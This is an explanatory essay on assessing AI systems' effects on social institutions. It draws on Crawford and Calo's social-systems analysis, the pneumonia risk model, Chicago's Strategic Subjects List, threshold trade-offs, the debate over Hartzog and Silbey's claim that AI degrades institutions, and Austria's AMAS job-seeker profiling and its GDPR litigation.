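# Assessing the effects of AI systems on social institutions, from conception to deployment

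## What social-systems analysis is and what it asks at each stage

Social-systems analysis is the study of what an AI system does to everyone it affects, from the day an organisation first considers it through years of routine use. Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, named and described it in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (2016), a short comment in *Nature*. They were concerned with the use of AI in social institutions, meaning lasting organisations or practices with their own roles, rules and purposes, such as courts, hospitals and public employment services. When such an institution adopts an AI system, its staff may decide differently, it may spend its money differently, and the people it serves may find it easier or harder to question a decision, all effects that tests of the software's accuracy mostly miss.

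The comment appeared in October 2016, the same week the White House published a report on the future of AI. Crawford and Calo had helped to organise the workshops behind that report. They pointed out that physicians already used AI systems to guide diagnoses, and that lenders and employers used them to help choose borrowers and recruits. Yet researchers had "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" of such uses on people.

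### Three responses that fall short

Companies mostly followed a pattern that Crawford and Calo call "deploy and comply", in which they release a system, follow the law and industry practice, and fix whatever causes an outcry. Google adjusted its image-recognition software in 2015 after it labelled an African American couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its ban on pictures of nude children after protests over its removal of the famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Such repairs address the particular fault, but they come after the harm and depend on somebody noticing it. Anyone can see and share a mislabelled photograph, but a person refused a bank loan has no easy way to learn that similar applicants were also refused.

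"Values in design" starts earlier, while a product is being designed. Developers who use a framework such as value sensitive design identify the people with a stake in the product, ask them about matters like privacy, such as through focus groups, and build the answers into the product. Crawford and Calo wanted AI developers to do more of this, but objected that it tends to begin after someone has decided to build. It helps developers decide how to make a product, but is much less help in deciding whether to make it at all or whether a prototype is too unreliable for a hospital.

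Meanwhile, public debate was full of thought experiments. Some concerned a superhuman intelligence that would rule or destroy humanity. Others revived the trolley problem, a 1967 puzzle in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one, and asked how a self-driving car should choose in a similar situation. Even a perfect answer to that question would not help a city decide whether to invest in autonomous cars or public transport, determine how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, or predict how the cars will affect congestion and jobs.

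Crawford and Calo consider all three responses valuable but insufficient, even in combination. They want the fourth approach, social-systems analysis, to consider every effect that an AI system might have on anyone involved, which is impossible if taken literally. They give no rule for when to stop looking or how to weigh one effect against another, so the approach is closer to a research programme than to a method. They do ask which differences in wealth and access to services shaped the data, whether the risks fall on the same people as the rewards, and who gets to ask for an explanation. Wealthy investors, for example, can demand one from their financial advisers, while low-income loan applicants often cannot find out why a lender turned them down.

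### The pneumonia model

For one of their two main examples, Crawford and Calo describe a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would develop complications. The model worked well in most situations but made one serious error. Its output would have sent patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The error arose because hospital staff automatically sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, so the records the model learned from rarely showed these patients as having needed further care.

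To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on an ordinary ward 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would develop complications, compared with 10 of every 100 other patients, and that intensive care cuts the figure for asthma patients to 5. The records then show complications in 5 of every 100 patients with asthma and 10 of every 100 others. A model fitted to them will learn that asthma lowers the risk, which correctly describes the records. But the hospital needs to know these patients' risk without intensive care, which its records don't contain. If doctors had followed the model, they would have withdrawn the treatment that made these patients look safe.

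More of the usual testing would not have helped, because developers normally check a model on records held back from training, and those records would have contained the same pattern. Someone had to know the admission rule to spot the problem. Crawford and Calo would therefore have an analyst study the hospital's guidelines, and outside influences on patient records such as insurance policies, before trusting what a model learns from those records.

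### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many systems in public institutions produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some outcome. A score has no effect until the institution picks a threshold, the value at which staff act. An imaginary hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate overnight, and its nurses can give some patients extra checks. The table compares two thresholds with the nurses' current practice of relying on their own judgement.

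| How the hospital chooses whom to check | Patients checked | Correctly flagged | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 or more | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Score of 50 or more | 250 | 42 | 208 | 8 |
| Nurses' present judgement | 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 |

A false positive is a person the system flags wrongly, and a false negative is a person it misses. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds 12 more patients but adds 138 false positives. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a patient does harm *M* and flagging one needlessly does harm *F*, then flagging a patient whose chance of deteriorating is *p* makes sense when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the harms are equal, the cut-off is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless flag, the cut-off falls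 to 0.2. Whoever sets a threshold is therefore judging how bad one error is relative to the other, even if nobody has discussed it.

The bottom row allows a status quo comparison, which measures the proposed system against what the institution does now rather than against perfection. At a threshold of 70, the score looks poor on its own because seven in ten flags are wrong, but it finds ten more patients than the nurses do with the same number of checks. The table does not show whether finding those ten patients justifies the cost of the software.

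### Chicago's list

Crawford and Calo's second example is a Chicago police programme to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The programme produced a list of people, the Strategic Subjects List, rather than the "heat maps" that Crawford and Calo describe. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model with federal money. The first version used two inputs. One was how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later died by homicide, and the other was how many such links the person had through another person arrested with them. Recent arrests counted for more. On 26 March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list, and district commanders were to decide what to do about them.

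*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is an evaluation of this pilot by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They could not run an experiment because the police department would not assign people to the list at random. For the city as a whole, they modelled monthly homicides over about a decade and looked for a change when the list was introduced. For individuals, they compared people on the list with similar people who were not. This was possible because police staff had vetted the list by hand and districts had their own quotas, so many people with high scores were left off. The researchers drew the comparison group from 17,754 people with arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted it to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history and risk. They followed both groups for a year.

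Homicides fell by about four a month when the list was introduced. But the researchers found a similar fall when they tested false starting dates from the preceding months, so the decline had begun before the list. Listed people were neither more nor less likely than a matched comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after March 2013, three were on the list. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this figure calls for caution because it rests on nine people, against five in the comparison group.

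Only 3 of the 426 people on the list were killed in a homicide within a year, and 402 of that year's 405 homicide victims were not on it. Yet Saunders and colleagues estimated that a listed person's risk was 233 times that of the average resident. When an event is rare enough, a model can be very good at finding people at raised risk and still be nearly useless for predicting whom it will happen to.

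How officers used the list matters as much. Commanders had received almost no guidance. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in over two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers only to make contact with the people on it, and recorded contacts rose. The police department explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so a tool meant to prevent violence was being used to find leads. Saunders and colleagues also argue that false positives matter much more when the response is invasive than when it is inexpensive and benign, so nobody could have set a sensible threshold for Chicago's list before deciding what would happen to the people on it.

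An analyst following Crawford and Calo would have asked residents about local policing and weighed the police data against their accounts. Crawford and Calo also suggest asking whether the police use similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct. Such techniques existed, and Saunders and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Ridgeway and MacDonald that set its threshold for problem officers at 0.5, which treats a missed problem officer and a wrongly flagged good one as equally serious errors.

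The list kept growing after the pilot, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The later versions scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including people with no convictions, but gave no score to gunshot victims with no arrest record. The police put the scores into arrest reports and shared them with the county sheriff, and did not revise them from August 2016 to January 2019. About 16 per cent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district intelligence officer believed that all of them were. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND's evaluation of version 1 came out, the department announced that it was already using version 5. It ended the programme, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants, on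 1 November 2019.

### Four stages, four questions

Crawford and Calo list the stages as conception, design, deployment and regulation. For following one system through one institution, it helps to use conception, design, implementation and deployment instead. Implementation is the period between finishing the model and using it routinely, when much of what went wrong in Chicago happened. Regulation can come from outside at any of these stages.

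At conception, an organisation decides what problem to address and whether to build or buy a system. The analyst asks what the institution would do differently if it had the prediction. No system exists yet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the costs and results of present practice, interviews with staff and the people they serve, the experience of other places, and structured exercises in imagining what could happen. Some governments also require official assessment forms before launch. An analyst who asked in Chicago what the institution would do differently would have found a gap at once, as Saunders and colleagues ended up doubting whether the pilot counted as a prevention strategy.

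At the design stage, developers choose the data, the prediction target, the thresholds and the decision that the output will inform. The analyst asks what shaped the records and whether the target matches the decision. Historical data are available by this stage, so developers can simulate whom the system would have flagged. The pneumonia model had the right target but misleading records. Chicago's model gave likely victims and likely shooters the same kind of score, although the two groups presumably need different treatment. Its later versions also counted arrests that ended in acquittal the same as any other arrest.

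During implementation, the institution tests the finished system and fits it to its staff, routines and rules. Analysts now ask what people will actually do with the output. A silent trial runs the system on real cases without letting the output affect anyone, while a live pilot lets it affect real decisions on a limited scale. A silent trial in Chicago could have shown that the list would contain three of the next 405 homicide victims, but it took a live pilot with observers in the room to learn that officers would use the list to look for suspects.

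Deployment is routine use at full scale, together with the changes that appear only after many people or organisations have adopted the system. The analyst asks whether the institution has changed and whether the predictions still fit it. Acting on a prediction can change the conditions that produced the data, which is known as a performative effect. Later versions of Chicago's score used arrests as inputs, so closer police attention to high scorers could have raised their scores further. Without evaluations of those versions, there is no way to tell whether it did. Evidence is best at this stage because outcomes, complaints and budgets can be examined, and a randomised trial is sometimes possible. But the institution has by then signed contracts and rearranged its work, so acting on the evidence is harder than at earlier stages.

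### Why testing a model is not testing an institution

The idea behind social-systems analysis is older than AI. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, trace it to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had bought machines that could shave coal off enormous faces, but the expected surge in output per worker did not come, so he called in researchers from the Tavistock Institute. They found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and that pride and rivalry between teams had kept the work going. The new machines needed many men at once, and the new measure of productivity hid what each contributed. Although nothing was wrong with the machines, discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains.

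The Tavistock researchers called the combination of machinery and work groups a "socio-technical system". Engineers ask whether the code works, runs reliably in the laboratory and meets the customer's specification. Chen and Metcalf keep those questions and also ask how a system performs once people encounter it. They use "sociotechnical" to name an empirical method, and are impatient with its use for anything messy or too hard to do. In their view, this means developers cannot disown responsibility for what happens after deployment.

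*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. At the time, developers mainly tested what their models could do in isolation. The paper calls this the capability layer and proposes two more, human interaction and systemic impact. In its example of misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the model and whether the product labels its output, so finding out requires studying people as they use it. Effects on public knowledge also depend on norms of sharing and on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

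These layers sort evaluations by what they examine, whereas the four stages sort them by date. Weidinger and colleagues expect work on all three layers to go on at the same time. For the pneumonia model, the capability layer would cover accuracy on past records, the interaction layer would cover whether doctors follow the model against their own judgement, and the systemic layer would cover what happens to intensive-care admissions across the hospital. The model did well on the capability layer, but the danger lay in the other two.

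Weidinger and colleagues draw on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), in which Andrew Selbst and four co-authors described five errors that computer scientists make when they draw a boundary around a problem. The framing error is leaving out the people who act on a model's output, such as Chicago's commanders. The portability error is moving a system to a setting where its assumptions fail. The formalism error is reducing a disputed idea like fairness to a formula. The ripple-effect error is overlooking how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already there, as the mine owner did. Solutionism is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Crawford and Calo make a very similar complaint about values in design.

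### What counts as an effect on an institution

An AI system can affect individuals, as when it leads to a missed medical complication or a needless police stop. It can also change institutions in ways that no single case reveals. Five kinds of change come up repeatedly, including changes in expertise and discretion. Expertise is what staff know how to do and can pass on to their successors. An analyst can test it by checking whether staff still do the job well when the system is down. Discretion is their freedom to depart from a rule or a recommendation, and how often they override the system is a rough measure of it. Less discretion is not always a loss, since staff may have used it arbitrarily.

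Accountability requires that an identifiable person can give reasons for a decision and that somebody can reverse it. Money includes the purchase price, the hours that staff spend checking output, and the institution's dependence on a supplier. Chicago's police, for example, had still not received their model from the university that built it when they told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that they meant to end the programme. Trust is the belief of staff and public that the institution is competent and means what it says. It changes slowly and for many reasons, so it is the hardest of the five to trace to any one system.

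### Does AI degrade institutions by design?

Social-systems analysis examines a given system before judging whether it will help or harm. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, think the question is largely settled. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that the ordinary use of AI systems degrades civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the press, and will probably destroy them. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, stresses that the harm need not involve misuse. Hartzog and Silbey define AI broadly, including predictive and automated decision systems as well as language models.

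Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine, and "organisation" for the hospitals that embody them. They argue that institutions last because people inside and outside believe in their purpose and competence, because roles in a hierarchy make someone answerable, and because members can dispute the rules and gradually change them. They contend that AI undermines all three conditions.

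Hartzog and Silbey's first premise, about expertise, is that staff who hand tasks to a machine lose practice, and the institution loses the chance for new employees to adapt what their predecessors knew. They describe a dilemma in which staff grow less skilled and less valued when the system is right, and somebody has to find and repair the errors when it is wrong. Repairing errors is an ordinary expense that an institution can weigh against its savings. The loss of skill and value is more serious, but the evidence they offer for it is early and includes a survey in which knowledge workers reported on their own mental effort.

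The second premise is that AI "short-circuits" decisions. For example, an insurer's filter rejects a medical bill, and the patient learns only that the cost of care has gone up. Staff could once read the rule and argue about it, but now it is hidden in software. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who passes an unusually long sentence because a system calculated the ideal term in a way nobody can explain. They also worry about dissent. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders and declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. A machine in his post, however good its judgement, would have had no standing to refuse and nothing to lose by doing so. In a footnote, they credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with a milder version of the premise, in which AI shifts judgement more than it replaces it, for example from staff on a hospital ward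 to the people who write the code. That version is easier to test because an analyst can find out who chose the threshold.

The third premise is that AI isolates people. Working with a machine replaces working with colleagues, and so removes the friction through which people learn to handle differences and come to share a purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Among recipients, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. These figures mostly measure irritation with bad work, which falls far short of a collapse of solidarity. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, nonetheless considers this charge probably the hardest to dispute.

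Hartzog and Silbey's argument also depends heavily on the premise that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will wear down safeguards. They make this point in reply to a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to admit AI into bureaucracies only where humans stay answerable, staff can verify that the system works, and legitimacy does not suffer. They may well be right, but the premise is more about incentives than about the design of AI, and incentives differ between a well-funded court and a struggling hospital. Hartzog and Silbey also insist that AI would do serious harm even under ideal conditions, but they offer much less support for that stronger claim.

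Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to work. He makes this objection in the abstract of a reply that Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints. Hartzog and Silbey concede that real institutions are fragile and often ineffective, but never compare AI with the status quo. Jotwell quotes the reply's example of a person who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to flawed AI help may be no help at all. Horwitz notes, with some amusement, that Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman drafted the reply with the AI model Claude, but neither fact undermines the objection.

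The thesis is also too broad. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article warmly but wants the word "Generative" in its title, because the critique fits current approaches and not every possible kind of AI. Chicago's list suggests that it does not fit all predictive systems either. The first model had two inputs, and a commander could have understood it in a few minutes. It also didn't take decisions away from anyone. Commanders kept wide discretion and had too little instruction in exercising it, which is close to the opposite of a short circuit. The worry about expertise applies better to the officer who assumed that every scored person was a gang member.

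Horwitz notes that newsrooms survived the move from typewriters to computers, and that public trust in institutions and respect for hierarchy inside them were falling long before chatbots. AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. Horwitz still sides partly with Hartzog and Silbey, and reads the dispute as one about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the danger as catastrophic and irreversible, which would make waiting for proof reckless. Much then depends on what an institution can undo. Chicago switched its system off, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General still had to recommend that the police delete the scores from their databases and make sure that outside agencies had lost access. Lost expertise would be harder to restore, if Hartzog and Silbey are right that it passes from one employee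 to the next.

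## Austria's score for job-seekers' prospects

The Austrian public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), wanted to spend less on people who would probably find work anyway or probably not find it at all, and more on those in between. From 2016 it developed a system to sort job-seekers into these groups, the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), or labour-market opportunities assistance system, which the Austrian press and public called the "AMS algorithm". The AMS thus had a use in mind before it built the system, whereas Chicago's police had a list of names before they had decided what to do with it. AMAS never went into compulsory use, but most of its likely effects on job-seekers followed from choices the service made at conception and design.

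### What the service wanted

Austria's unemployment rate rose from 6.7 per cent in 2011 to 9.1 per cent in 2016, according to Marte-Huainigg's *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (2020), a set of training slides for advisers. The employment service's budget stagnated over the same period. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) traces the project through eight official and technical documents from 2017 to 2019. At first the aim was to serve more people with the same money. By February 2019 the labour ministry expected the system to save money and staff, though it still sorted job-seekers into three groups in the same way.

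The service justified the sorting by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes do little for the job chances of people with very good or very poor prospects. A forecast of who will find work cannot confirm this, because it does not measure the effect of the programmes. It also does not determine who should be helped. Allhutter and colleagues point out that Australia, Ireland and Sweden use statistical profiling to find the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment and support them first.

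### Two predictions and three groups

The Viennese research company Synthesis Forschung built the model. Its documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), defines short-term success as at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and long-term success as at least 180 days within two years. People with a short-term chance of success above 66 per cent go into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25 per cent go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

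The high group was to get fewer programmes because its members were expected to manage without them, and the middle group was to get the most. Accounts differ on how much the low group would have lost. Allhutter and colleagues describe reduced support and referral to an outside organisation. PPC Land, a trade news site for online marketing, cites a later court ruling and reports that this group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of measures and lost only expensive specialised training. Even if that was the only loss, the score would have determined who had a realistic chance of retraining for a skilled job.

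Both predictions come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The model adds up points for a person's recorded traits and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The traits are sex, age band, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, type of occupation, employment history over four years and the state of the regional labour market. Everyone with the same combination of traits gets the same score, and 81,000 combinations are possible.

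The service planned separate models for people with incomplete records, such as recent migrants, and for different lengths of unemployment. Allhutter and colleagues count 96 models. The documentation gives coefficients for only one, which estimates the short-term chance of employment for people with complete records on their first day of unemployment. It gives none for the long-term models used to identify the low group.

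### Two people who differ in one trait

One hypothetical job-seeker is an Austrian man of 27 who left school at the minimum age and works in services. He has no recorded health impairment and lives in the most favourable type of region. He was employed for at least 1,028 days of the past four years, had one short spell of unemployment and took part in no programme. The equation gives him 0.10 points to start with and 0.65 for the earlier spell. His total of 0.75 converts to a chance of 67.9 per cent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record loses 0.14 points, and her total of 0.61 converts to 64.8 per cent, which puts her in the middle group.

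The table changes one of the man's traits at a time. It assumes that anyone outside the high group has a long-term chance of at least 25 per cent, which is almost certainly true at these levels.

| Change to the man's record | Points | Short-term chance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% | High |
| Woman | −0.14 | 64.8% | Middle |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 65.0% | Middle |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 51.2% | Middle |
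| Health impairment | −0.67 | 52.0% | Middle |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 71.3% | High |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 66.8% | High |
| Lives in the region type with the largest deduction | −0.83 | 48.0% | Middle |

Care duties lower the score by a further 0.15 points, but only for women. If the woman in the example had them, her chance would fall to 61.3 per cent. The service defended this difference by saying that care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects in its data.

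The deduction reflects other women's outcomes rather than anything this woman has done. Synthesis estimated the equation from cases in 2015 and 2016, when women found work less often than men with otherwise similar records. If some employers passed over women, their decisions are in the data and lower the score of a woman who has never applied to them. The coefficient cannot separate discrimination from other causes, such as differences between jobs that the model groups together as "services". The model also subtracts the same number of points for being a woman at every age and in every trade. Allhutter and colleagues object that disadvantages do not add up in this way. They also note that the law lets the service collect data on how employers recruit, but that the service used none of this data in the model.

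The service replied to such criticism that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, since a model that ignored sex would overstate many women's chances. In the example, the deduction even helps the woman, because it moves her from a group that gets little help into the one that gets the most. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction would move a woman out of that group. Among people with complete records, at the start of unemployment, Holl and colleagues put 39 per cent of men's cases and 21 per cent of women's in the high group, and 3 and 5 per cent in the low group. That leaves about 58 per cent of men's cases and 74 per cent of women's in the middle group. For this population, the plan would therefore have steered women towards support more often than men, a point mostly missed in the public argument about the −0.14.

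People with patchy records or long spells of unemployment were more likely to be placed in the low group. In Vienna, 29 per cent of cases with fragmented work histories fell into the low group on the first day and none into the high group. Among people with a "migration background", 31 per cent were in the low group after six months. Among those with complete records who were still unemployed after two years, 65 per cent were in the low group.

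Some of the other coefficients look strange at first. People with spells of unemployment in three or four of the past four years gain 1.98 points, probably because many are seasonal workers whose employers take them back. Having attended a training programme lowers the score by 0.21 points, and having held a subsidised job lowers it by 0.43. Advisers may have sent people who were already struggling to these programmes, so the negative coefficients don't mean that the programmes did harm. As with the pneumonia model, the records show how people fared after whatever help they got, not how they would have fared without it.

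### How often the groups were right

Holl and colleagues report that, for people with complete records at the start of unemployment, the forecast was correct for 85 per cent of the low group and 80 per cent of the high group. At those rates, about 2,600 of their 440,000 cases would involve someone in the low group who reached the long-term target anyway. About 28,000 would involve someone in the high group who did not get 90 days' work and would have had less help in the meantime.

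Allhutter and colleagues criticise the use of a hit rate for each outer group. This measure shows what share of the group's members belong there, but not how many people who belong there were placed elsewhere, and a developer can raise it by making the group smaller. The documentation gives no hit rate for the middle group. It describes a method of choosing cut-offs that weighs both kinds of error equally, but the service later told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it had set them so that errors would be concentrated in the middle group, where support was most generous. The policy it described to the ombud is more sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which mistakes do more harm, and the service explained it only when an oversight body asked.

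One argument in the service's favour is that advisers, who judged prospects themselves before AMAS, tended to be gloomier than the software, according to a report by the Austrian Ombudsman Board. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the advisers were being cautious. Neither point establishes whether the advisers or the software were more accurate, which would require knowing how often the advisers were right about the same cases.

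### The adviser's final say

The service's main reply to its critics was that AMAS was only advisory. In a 2019 leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, the ministry (BMASGK) described the model as proposing a grouping and promised that a research institute would observe the introduction and report any problems. Advisers were to discuss the score with the job-seeker and then decide. They could consider motivation, debt, addiction or housing, which the model did not record. If the job-seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to write that down.

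An adviser who knows that a client has just finished a course, or is about to be evicted, can correct a score that leaves this out, but Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers would have the time. Counselling sessions were already short and workloads heavy, and the service wanted AMAS to make the process faster. Yet the service also expected advisers to tell each client the result, name the factors behind it, and give reasons whenever they overruled it, so agreeing with the score would take the least work.

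Advisers would also have had little information for spotting mistakes, because the model's categories are so coarse that a list of the factors behind a score rarely reveals whether it is wrong for a particular person. In Poland, where employment offices used a similar profiling system, a 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues found that counsellors hardly ever changed the profile. Synthesis did not discuss daily use in its original documentation, but in a 2019 follow-up paper it called the score a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first.

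Allhutter and colleagues worked from documents before the national launch, so their account of what advisers would do is a forecast. The Polish evidence concerns real behaviour, but under different rules. Allhutter and colleagues do establish that the service planned for both quicker interviews and careful disagreement with the score by advisers, although these aims conflict.

Austrian equality law forbids the service from treating people unjustly because of sex or ethnic background. Allhutter and colleagues, citing the researcher Paola Lopez, argue that the model could lawfully include these traits only because an adviser, not the model, formally made the decision. AMAS's legality under data protection law soon also depended on whether the adviser or the model made the decision.

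### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day the service had planned to make it compulsory, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority argued that no law clearly allowed the service to profile job-seekers. It also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. It reasoned that only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and that with shortened interviews they might adopt the score routinely.

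The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made with no human involvement, and that the service's guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers. It set aside the point about short interviews and held that whether staff would follow the guidelines was separate from whether the processing was lawful. Allhutter and colleagues, however, thought the protection depended on whether staff followed them.

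The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, which waited for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided on loans, but a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's action depended heavily on it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the judgment also settled a dispute among lawyers by reading Article 22 as a ban with exceptions.

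Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned the Austrian ruling of 2020. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, it rejected part of the authority's case, finding that the service had a sufficient legal basis for processing job-seekers' data in general. However, it held that giving advisers the final say was not enough to take AMAS outside Article 22. Training and guidelines might keep the score from being the only influence on the grouping, but it could still be the decisive one. The lower court had never established how advisers would use the score or how much weight other information would carry, so it had to hear the case again.

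On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service a second time, holding that AMAS did not breach the GDPR. PPC Land reports that the court relied on several safeguards. Advisers always interviewed the job-seeker first, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could ask a specialist in their office to check a doubtful score. Managers could see how often advisers made changes and step in if an adviser accepted every score. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would.

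This analysis examined the adviser's role more closely than the first ruling had. Still, the reported safeguards are instructions and controls, while the authority was worried about advisers' habits. AMAS had run only as a pilot, so nobody had observed advisers using it in every interview with a full caseload. Data on how often advisers in the pilot overruled the score, and whether they were right to, would have been better evidence for either side.

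AMAS no longer existed by the time of the ruling. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, told reporters that the authority's order had also covered storage, so the service had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020. He put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the service would not revive the project, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry from the EU agency Eurofound, describes the ruling as supporting "continued use" of the tool, although it had already been deleted. The entry adds that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

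### Who should get the help

Under Article 22, the case depended on whether the adviser or the software made the decision. An adviser with plenty of time and real independence would have fully satisfied the court. That adviser could have helped a client whom the model had wrongly placed in the low group, but a client correctly placed there would still have lost access to the expensive training under the service's policy. Giving advisers the final decision therefore protects people much better from a mistaken score than from a mistaken policy for using accurate scores.

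The evidence suggests that the rule was mistaken. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving resources from the first group to the second, as the service had proposed, would not have brought the expected gains in efficiency. The evaluation recommends giving priority to the most disadvantaged job-seekers, which is nearly the opposite of AMAS's purpose.

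In its report on AMAS, the Austrian Ombudsman Board observed that if the forecasts for people with poor prospects were usually correct, then the employment service's support had not improved those people's chances. The service could take that as a reason to stop paying for the support or to find something better, and the score offers no basis for choosing between them. Judging the model by its hit rate even favours the first choice, because if advisers found a programme that got many people in the low group into work, the model's forecasts for them would turn out wrong.

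Withdrawing help could have the opposite, and worse, performative effect. Some people would stay unemployed because they had not been offered a course. Their outcomes would enter the data for the next version of the model, which would then give people like them lower scores. Allhutter and colleagues raised this risk in 2020, but AMAS never ran long enough for anyone to measure it.

All of this could be investigated without a finished system. WIFO (2022) reconstructed the three groups for people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. The service did not announce AMAS until October 2018.

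## Forecasting an unemployment score's effects from existing records

An employment service has records of who lost a job, what help they received and how long they stayed unemployed. Zezulka and Genin (2024) explain in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* how a service can use these records to estimate, before scoring anybody, how a scoring policy would affect unemployment. They tried the method on about 100,000 Swiss records from 2003 and modelled one of their policies on Austria's AMAS.

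Zezulka and Genin argue that a prediction is fair or unfair only once an institution decides how to use it. Overestimating a woman's risk, for example, moves her up the queue if the service helps high-risk people first, but denies her a training place if the service regards them as hopeless cases. They therefore propose "prospective fairness", which means comparing an inequality in people's lives today with its likely size after launch. They chose the gap between women's and men's rates of long-term unemployment, but don't claim that it is the only inequality that matters.

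### How a score changes what it predicts

The method uses five variables. *A* is a sensitive trait, here gender, and *X* stands for other features such as education and work history. *R* is the risk score, which the model calculates from *A* and *X*. *D* is the caseworker's decision about which programme a person attends, if any. *Y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed and 0 otherwise.

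Zezulka and Genin draw these as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Before launch, developers can calculate *R* for past cases, but no caseworker has seen it, so there is no arrow from *R* to *D*. Launching the system adds that arrow. The programme a person attends affects whether they find work, so the score is now performative, meaning that it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

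Genin and Zezulka's lecture slides, *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, distinguish two scales of performative effect. On the small scale, a prediction about one person changes what happens to that person. This effect is usually intended, and a service can anticipate it because somebody has to decide what staff will do with the score. On the large scale, a model changes how a whole population behaves, as when people stay at home because of an epidemic forecast. These effects are much harder to foresee, and the method leaves them out.

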